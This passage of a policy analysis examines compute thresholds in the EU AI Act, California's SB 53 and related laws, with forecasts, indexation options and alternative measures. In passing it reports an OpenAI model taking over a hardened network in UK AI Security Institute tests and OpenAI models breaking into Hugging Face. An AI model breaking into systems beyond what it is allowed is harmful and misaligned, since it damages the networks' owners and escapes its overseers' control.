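They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, divided it among training runs of different sizes in the pattern of earlier years, and counted the runs above each threshold. Suppose, for example, that developers use 10^27 FLOP on training in a year, and 30% of it goes to runs of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough for ten such runs. If total compute triples and the share stays the same, it is enough for 30. They repeated the calculation with different values for the uncertain inputs to produce the ranges.

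The number of models above the threshold grows largely because the threshold is fixed. Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, and found a stable 14 to 16 new models a year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts faster growth in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP: about 10 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranges from 10, if investment stalls, to 80, if it booms and spreads across more developers. Epoch AI counts only notable models with their own new training run, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model. A law that treated every later version as a separate model would produce higher totals.

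No full public count for 2026 is available to test either forecast. Epoch AI's latest list has 33 models at or above 10^25, and another 22 that Epoch thinks are below that level but cannot rule out. The list includes nothing released after mid-2025. Adding Grok 4, which the list omits, brings the total to 34. Three of these exceed 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. The table compares these totals with the forecasts, using a constant growth rate to estimate where Kumar and Manning's medians would be now.

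| Count | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Identified publicly, mostly to mid-2025 | At least 34 | 3 |
| On course for Kumar and Manning's medians, December 2026 | About 64 | About 11 |
| Epoch AI's forecast, start of 2027 | No figure used here | About 30 |
| Kumar and Manning's medians, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The true totals are certainly higher than the counts of identified models, because developers have released many large models since mid-2025, including several generations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies do not publish the figures needed to work out how much higher.

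Even the older part of the list is uncertain. Epoch AI describes only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It estimated several of the others from the models' benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The method will also become less reliable as training techniques improve, because a high score will no longer imply a large training run.

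If the Commission's evaluation unit stayed at 36 people, the forecast total of 165 models would mean a workload of between four and five models per person, although many of the models would be old and several would share a provider.

### Reinforcement learning and compute spent at use

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Two models with the same total compute were therefore roughly comparable. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which can add far more capability per operation than pre-training.

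Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, from 10% to 71% on a US mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training. That would take the total from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24, still well below the EU's threshold. By the relationship Pistillo and Villalobos used, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have reduced prediction error by less than 3%. Prediction error and competition scores measure different things, but such a small reduction in error would be unlikely to turn a low score into a high one.

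A compute threshold counts every operation equally, so a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training has the same total as one with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, though the second will probably reason much better. As the mix of pre-training and reinforcement learning changes, a given total no longer corresponds to a particular level of ability, and raising or lowering the threshold cannot fix this.

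In 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Such growth cannot last because it would soon use up the available chips, but it could make reinforcement learning the larger part of training. More models would then cross the threshold on reinforcement learning alone. Capability has already accelerated. Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

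No threshold counts the compute used to run a model. That compute can improve the model's performance after training ends, which further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Tools such as a web browser can also improve performance without any change in training, and Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them.

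Falling prices let more people use this capacity. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA-diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

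The price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. Prices can therefore fall without technical progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It examines open models separately because anyone can offer them, and competition leaves less room for high margins.

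These prices measure the cost of running models, so they can't substitute for e, which concerns training, but they affect what someone can achieve with a model that is already available. If an attacker can afford ten attempts at a break-in, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the price falls 13-fold, the same money buys 130 attempts, and the chance rises to 73%. This increase doesn't affect whether the model meets the threshold, because it involves no additional training.

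### A cost that companies cut anyway

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that a compute threshold works against developers' ordinary business interests. He compares it with US banking rules that depend on how much capital a bank holds. Companies generally want to grow, so a rule based on size uses a quantity they are trying to increase. Compute, however, is a cost, so a developer that can get the same result with less of it will do so even without a law, and a threshold gives it another reason to.

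Ball's example was a model from the Canadian company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. Startups and universities have to economise on compute because they cannot afford more chips, and US export controls force most Chinese developers to do the same. Small efficiency gains save large companies millions of dollars, and their methods spread as employees change jobs.

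Ball's argument is weaker for leading developers, who have become more efficient but still increased their training compute about fivefold a year, because they used the efficiency gains to build better models. Ball accepts that they aim for massive scale. His argument is strongest for developers who want to match an existing capability, since they have no reason to use more compute than that takes. Their models are also the ones that fall below a fixed threshold.

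Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written later in 2024, replies that compute only has to be a cheap first filter for deciding which models to test, which is also Heim and Koessler's view. New dangers are likely to appear first in the models with the most compute. Without a filter, an authority would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford more easily than startups.

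In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only about 30 were above 10^25. Filtering at 10^25 FLOP would have avoided about nine-tenths of the tests.

This answers Ball on how to find a danger when it first appears, but not on what happens afterwards. Suppose tests of the largest models reveal that they can help a novice make a pathogen. Two years later, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute may be able to do the same, but it will fall below the threshold. Transformer's article explicitly leaves open whether a threshold should rise or fall in the long term.

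### Raising the number or lowering it

A threshold meant to cover the frontier has to rise by a factor of g each year. The EU's threshold was a fifth of the largest run in December 2023, and to stay at a fifth it would have had to rise from 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^27 by December 2026. A threshold meant to cover a fixed danger has to fall by a factor of e each year, which would have reduced the EU's figure to 10^22 by the same date.

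Those two figures differ by a factor of (5 × 10)^3, or 125,000. With the lowest value in each range, the factor is still (4 × 2)^3, or 512. Better measurements would narrow the uncertainty, but the gap between the two thresholds will keep growing as long as compute and efficiency both grow.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports a higher threshold. Ball objected that a threshold that follows the frontier would regulate only the largest companies, which already test their models, and miss smaller developers that reach the same capabilities with less compute. He also expected a fixed threshold to eventually cover much of the industry, and Kumar and Manning's forecast is consistent with this.

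*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below the threshold, the threshold must come down rather than follow the frontier up. But a lower threshold covers many more harmless models, as the 324 models above 10^23 show. It would also eventually fail, because if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a dangerous model, no authority could monitor every capable machine.

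OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a hardened company network in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but suppose it was 10^27 FLOP. At Ho's best guess for efficiency gains, another developer could match that ability with 10^25 FLOP two years later, although at the low end of Ho's range this would take more than six years. If the EU had meanwhile raised its threshold fivefold a year, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, and the second developer could match Astra with one twenty-fifth of the compute that triggers notification.

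## Revising the number or changing what is measured

Laws differ in who can raise or lower a compute threshold, what prompts them to do so, how long the change takes and what happens if they do nothing.

### From automatic adjustment to new legislation

Congress set the US merger threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for 25 years. Consumer prices roughly tripled in that time, so the increase to $50 million in 2001 did little more than restore the threshold's original value, which was about $47 million in 2001 prices. But the increase came in one step, and Wollmann found that mergers between rivals rose among the deals it exempted.

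The same legislation introduced indexation, the automatic adjustment of a threshold by a published formula. Every year since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission has recalculated the figure from US gross national product (GNP):

threshold = $50 million × (latest GNP ÷ GNP in fiscal year 2003)

In 2026 the ratio was about 2.68, which gave a threshold of $133.9 million. The threshold has risen by an average of about 4.6% a year. The agency has no discretion over the amount, and a company can estimate next year's figure from official statistics. GNP rises with output as well as prices, so the formula keeps the threshold at a constant share of the economy rather than at constant purchasing power.

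The Digital Services Act has a similar mechanism for its user threshold. If the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level of about 447 million, to about 470 million or 425 million, the Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the new population. The population has stayed between those two figures, so the threshold is still 45 million users.

The Digital Markets Act has no formula for updating its thresholds. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act every three years, and its first report was due by 3 May 2026. The Commission can change the method of counting users by delegated act, but only Parliament and the Council can change the threshold figures, after a proposal from the Commission. Parliament and the Council took 21 months to agree on the original Act.

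California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of industry and academics, and how simple a definition is to apply. The legislature does not have to respond. If it acted on the first report during its 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, by which time the largest training runs might have grown fivefold.

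| Mechanism | Who acts | Trigger | Speed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger indexation | Federal Trade Commission | Yearly change in GNP | Every year | The agency has no choice about acting |
| Digital Services Act | European Commission | 5% change in population | Months | 45 million stays |
| AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | "When necessary" | Three to six months after adoption | 10^25 stays |
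| SB 53 | State department advises, legislature decides | Yearly report | About a year after the report | 10^26 and $500 million stay |
| Digital Markets Act | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | Review every three years | Probably more than a year | The figures stay |
| Frontier-relative formula | Whoever publishes the result | A larger training run | At once, or on a fixed date | The threshold moves anyway |

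The AI Act's procedure is faster than new legislation, but only once the Commission decides to use it.

### What Article 51(3) asks of the Commission

Under Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary" for them "to reflect the state of the art". This is a duty, but the Commission judges when it arises. A member state that disagreed could sue the Commission for failing to act, but would have to persuade the Court of Justice that an update had become necessary. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires a yearly review of its list of high-risk uses but sets no such timetable for the compute threshold.

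The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for a change to the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must choose between them with little guidance from the text.

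The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of comment. Once it adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act, Parliament by a majority of all its members and the Council by a qualified majority, but neither can amend it. If the Commission adopted a new figure in mid-December 2026, it could take effect in mid-March 2027, or in mid-June if Parliament or the Council extended the period.

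The European Commission can also use this power to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators, and it has mentioned introducing "additional thresholds" as well as adjusting the existing one. It could therefore add a capability score alongside compute without new legislation. A threshold based on a company's revenue would be harder to add this way, because Article 51 classifies models by what they can do, and a delegated act may not change the essential elements of a law.

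### The European dispute over 10^25

Companies began asking for a higher threshold before the duties applied. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025, arguing that the lower figure would bring in less capable models than the legislature had intended. It accepted compute as the most practical measure for now and considered the amount of training data much worse.

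The submission also asked for an optional alternative based on capability. This would favour providers, because each could choose the measure that kept its model out. On Hobbhahn and colleagues' figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would leave the tier because its test results are too low, while DeepSeek-V3, which has better results, would stay out because it used too little compute.

The submission also requested that the Commission stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data, arguing that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part of the data they use. This would have made the increase in the threshold larger than it looked. If a developer used a quarter as much compute for synthetic data as for pre-training, as Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's phi-4, it could use up to 1.25 × 10^26 operations in total without crossing a threshold of 10^26.

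In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter called for the threshold to be revised. Yoshua Bengio and the other chairs and vice-chairs made the call in a statement that accompanies the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties. They thought 10^25 might have suited the handful of models above it when the Act passed, but expected hundreds of models to exceed it within a few years.

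The chairs proposed several remedies:

- updating the threshold;
- giving providers a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption;
- exploring thresholds that use capability or other factors besides compute;
- publishing enforcement priorities that confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

The request for a rapid way to contest the presumption addresses a real weakness, because Article 52 lets a provider argue for an exemption but sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. The enforcement priorities would be the quickest to introduce but the least secure, because a provider could not be sure that a court would follow them. The General Court's rulings on supervisory fees also show that the Commission can lose when it puts a rule in the wrong legal form.

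Reports differ on how far the chairs went. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) says the statement urged a higher threshold. The statement itself calls for an update and gives no figure, although its concern about hundreds of models clearly implies an increase. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26.

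That figure might have been too high for the chairs' purpose. Of the models identified publicly by mid-2025, only three exceeded 10^26, and they came from two companies, xAI and Anthropic. The chairs had named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the duties should cover. Neither o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro is among the three, but their developers have not published the compute used, and both models may have exceeded the threshold. The Commission would need the companies' confidential figures to tell whether a threshold of 10^26 leaves five providers in the tier or two.

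Bertuzzi reported on 30 July 2025 that France and Germany had also pushed for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Mistral, France's best-known developer, evidently stood to benefit, because Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the existing threshold but well below 10^26. A successful request for exemption could also have helped such a company without exempting every other model between the two figures, though each provider would have had to make its own case.

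At that point the Commission seemed ready to act. It wanted to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and it planned to brief the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, on 18 September 2025. But the Commission's list of Board meetings has none that September, and the Board next met on 24 October.

In February 2026, the Commission's internal list of priorities included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a note seen by MLex. The list put procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models first. Work on the criteria for systemic risk was "de-prioritised", though it was unclear whether that ruled out action in 2026. The Commission had thus put reviewing the threshold ahead of finding something better to measure,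 although the chairs had wanted both to happen together.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. He called this an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and remain predictable for companies.

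The amendment of the AI Act that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 left the rules on classification, exemption and systemic-risk duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, so it did not resolve the dispute. Parliament and the Council took less than eight months to revise much of the Act after the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, while the Commission has spent at least 16 months considering one number that it can change itself.

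In early December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25, and no delegated act to change it has become public. The AI Board met again on 18 November, and Uuk's account includes a review of technological developments but no decision on the threshold. If the Commission waited for the next meeting, due in early March 2027, before adopting a new figure, the change would probably not apply before June.

The politics have also changed since France and Germany asked for relief. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, critics including Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement is too weak. In November, several civil society groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify the compute and test results that providers declare. Raising the threshold now would release models from scrutiny soon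 after the first serious incidents.

A single increase would not have settled the matter for long. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a threshold raised tenfold will be as far behind the frontier after about 17 months as it was before the increase. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in August 2025, as the industry submission asked, it would now be facing nearly the same argument. A schedule or formula for updating the threshold would be more useful than a single correction.

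### Whether compute can have an index

Indexing merger thresholds to GNP works partly because a government statistics agency publishes the figure, no single company can move it much, and economists broadly agree on how to measure it. If the agency revised GNP by 1%, the merger threshold would change by about $1.3 million.

Compute has several possible indices, and they disagree about the direction as well as the size of the change:

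| Index | Yearly change in the threshold | What would stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest training run | Multiply by 5 (range 4 to 6) | Distance from the frontier |
| Chip performance per dollar | Multiply by 1.49 | Cost of a run at the threshold |
| Efficiency of training methods | Divide by 10 (range 2 to 50) | Ability of a model at the threshold |

The figures are from Epoch AI, except for the range and best guess in the last row, which are from an essay Anson Ho wrote for the same group. Choosing an index therefore means deciding what the law is for, which a statistician cannot do. That choice is much easier with merger thresholds, because inflation makes a dollar worth less and a higher figure corrects for it. An arithmetic operation does not lose value in the same way. Instead, developers can afford more operations and get more out of each one.

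The index of chip performance per dollar is closest to the merger formula. Starting from 10^25 in December 2023, it would give a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^25 three years later. A run at the threshold would cost roughly as much as it did in 2023, so the index would still keep out small developers that could not afford one. It would not limit the tier to a handful of frontier models, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown faster than chip performance per dollar. It would also fail to catch dangerous abilities as they became easier to reproduce.

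The efficiency index would suit a law aimed at fixed dangers, but it is the least certain. Its true value could be anywhere between 2 and 50, so an agency could defend cutting the threshold by half or by 98% in the same year. Any provider that the cut brought into the tier would have good grounds to challenge the calculation. Until researchers narrow that range, an authority would do better to reassess particular dangers with tests than to apply a formula.

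### A threshold that follows the frontier

The size of the largest training run is easier to estimate than efficiency, and it fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. By Kumar and Manning's count, a threshold of a tenth of the largest run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, however fast the industry grew. That would allow a small authority to plan its work, although the figure is for models and the chairs were counting providers.

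A formula that depends on the largest run lets one company set the threshold for all developers. Suppose the largest runs of five developers took 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the first three developers would drop out of the tier because of a rival's run. If the formula used a tenth of the median run instead, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and all five would remain in the tier.

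Using the median would also help protect confidential compute figures. If the Commission announced a threshold of one tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten and learn a figure the developer had kept confidential. The median of five runs reveals less, especially after rounding. The Commission should already have the necessary data, because providers above the threshold must report their compute. It would still need to decide whether to include models that companies keep for internal use, which may be the largest.

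A moving threshold is less predictable for a company planning a long training run. A developer might start a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the threshold is 4 × 10^26 and finish when it is 8 × 10^26, having prepared for duties that no longer apply. The law could avoid this by fixing the threshold every January and applying it to all runs that start that year. Developers would need the same protection if the threshold could also fall, since a lower figure could otherwise bring a model under the obligations halfway through training.

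When a formula of this kind works as intended, it releases older models from the tier without anyone having to consider whether they are safe. The current Act has the opposite problem. A provider can seek an exemption when it notifies the Commission, but if its model enters the tier by crossing 10^25 and later falls behind the frontier, the provider has no right to a fresh review. A formula could address both problems by releasing an old model only if tests show that it lacks certain dangerous abilities.

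### Measuring the developer, its revenue or its users

All of these formulas measure compute. Other proposals replace it or add other measures, and each measure tends to produce its own kinds of disputes and mistakes.

| Unit | Likeliest dispute | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Which operations count | Missing a capable model trained cheaply |
| Capability | Which tests to use and how hard to try | Missing an ability that the tests failed to bring out |
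| Developer's research spending | Which spending is on AI | Missing a small, efficient laboratory |
| Revenue | Which companies belong to the same group | Missing a laboratory that has nothing to sell yet |
| Users | Who counts as a user, and of which company | Missing unreleased models and downloaded copies |

Dean Ball criticized compute thresholds in 2024. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the developer instead of the model. They think much of the risk comes from how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its research from theft and how it uses unreleased models. They suggest a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustration.

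This has clear advantages over the current EU rules. A company that has crossed the threshold is covered whatever it does with a particular model, so disputes about distillation, later fine-tuning and internal use mostly disappear. A duty on the developer would also reach cases like the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, more easily than a duty that begins when a model goes on the market.

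A threshold of $1 billion in yearly research spending might fail in a case like DeepSeek's. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.788 million chip hours that the company reported for V3 cost about $5.6 million, less than 1% of the threshold. That figure omits staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of chips, so the company's yearly research spending must have been much higher. How much higher depends on which expenses are counted, and a regulator and a developer could easily disagree about that. The threshold might also cover a carmaker that spends heavily on driving software but has never trained a general-purpose model.

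SB 53's revenue test has the narrower purpose of identifying which developers above 10^26 operations can bear the cost of the fuller duties. Auditors already check revenue, and unlike compute it could easily be indexed. The statute does not index its $500 million threshold, but the threshold would become outdated slowly. If it rose by 4.6% a year, like the merger threshold, it would reach about $626 million after five years.

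A more serious weakness is that a laboratory can develop a capable model long before it earns revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system, and investors still valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A company like that could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and remain outside the "large" category. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A laboratory that first earned revenue in February 2027 and took in $2 billion by December would not become a large developer until January 2028.

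Disputes over revenue are likely to be about corporate structure, because California counts the revenue of a laboratory's affiliates but not that of a large customer that licenses its models and hires some of its staff without controlling the laboratory.

The number of users is a better measure for harms that grow with the size of the audience. If a chatbot gives dangerously bad medical advice to one user in 100,000, it affects about 450 people at 45 million users and 4 or 5 people at 450,000. The number of users is a poor measure of harms that need only one capable person. A model with 5,000 users could help one of them carry out a destructive cyberattack, but a user threshold would exclude the model.

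The EU now applies both a user threshold and a model threshold to OpenAI. Lena-Maria Böswald, a policy researcher whose analysis Uuk summarises, regards the Digital Services Act as the main law for risks from the design and use of ChatGPT, such as risks to elections and children. But that Act does not regulate how developers build or train models, so the AI Act is still needed for duties on model development. She suggests that the two enforcement teams share their risk assessments. Her analysis supports using the number of users to assign duties for a service, but not to replace a threshold on the model.

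Counting a model's users is also harder than counting visitors to a website. If a bank builds a model into an app with 10 million customers, those customers could count as users of the bank, the model's developer or both. The count would miss people who run a downloaded copy of the model, and it would not be available before the model's release.

### California's comparison

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's measured abilities and its effects in use. It evaluates each by how early a company can tell whether it meets the threshold, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it.

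The working group found general developer-level thresholds, such as the number of employees, undesirable in the current industry. A company with a small staff can build a very capable model, while a large company in another industry may do little with AI. This objection is strongest against measures of size unrelated to AI and weaker against the research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, since that at least reflects what the company is trying to build.

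The report favours compute over other measures of cost but objects to relying on it alone. Compute can be determined early, but it leaves out much of what affects a model's risk, including what happens after release. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) adds that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs let models trained with fewer operations pose similar risks. The working group saw promise in tests of risk and evidence of actual effects, but also practical problems in using either as a threshold today.

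The legislature followed part of this advice in SB 53 a few months later. The law's revenue test measures developer size, which the working group disliked as a general threshold, but it applies only alongside the compute test. The yearly review also covers whether a developer's status can be determined early and verified by outsiders, two of the report's three criteria. The working group had recommended that lawmakers be able to replace a metric as well as revise its value. Under SB 53, the department can recommend either change, but only the legislature can make it.

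### Joining two thresholds with "and" or "or"

A law that combines measures has to decide whether a model must meet all of them or only one. Suppose there are 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. A compute threshold catches 8 of the dangerous models and 12 harmless ones. A capability test catches 7 dangerous models and 5 harmless ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are roughly as follows:

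| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 |
| Capability test alone | 7 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| Both ("and") | 6 of 10 | 1 of 90 |
| Either ("or") | 9 of 10 | 16 of 90 |

Requiring a model to meet both criteria exempts almost all the harmless models but misses four dangerous ones. Accepting either criterion misses only one dangerous model but imposes unnecessary duties on more harmless ones. New York's original bill required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The AI Act is closer to accepting either criterion, because a model can enter the tier through its compute or through an individual designation.

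The two rules also differ in how much testing they need. With "and", the authority can start with compute, which is easier to measure, and test only the 20 models above the threshold. With "or", compute alone puts those 20 in the tier, but the authority must test the other 80 or find another reason to suspect a few of them. The AI Act leaves that search to the Commission and its scientific panel, so its "or" rule depends on their ability to spot capable models that developers had no duty to report.
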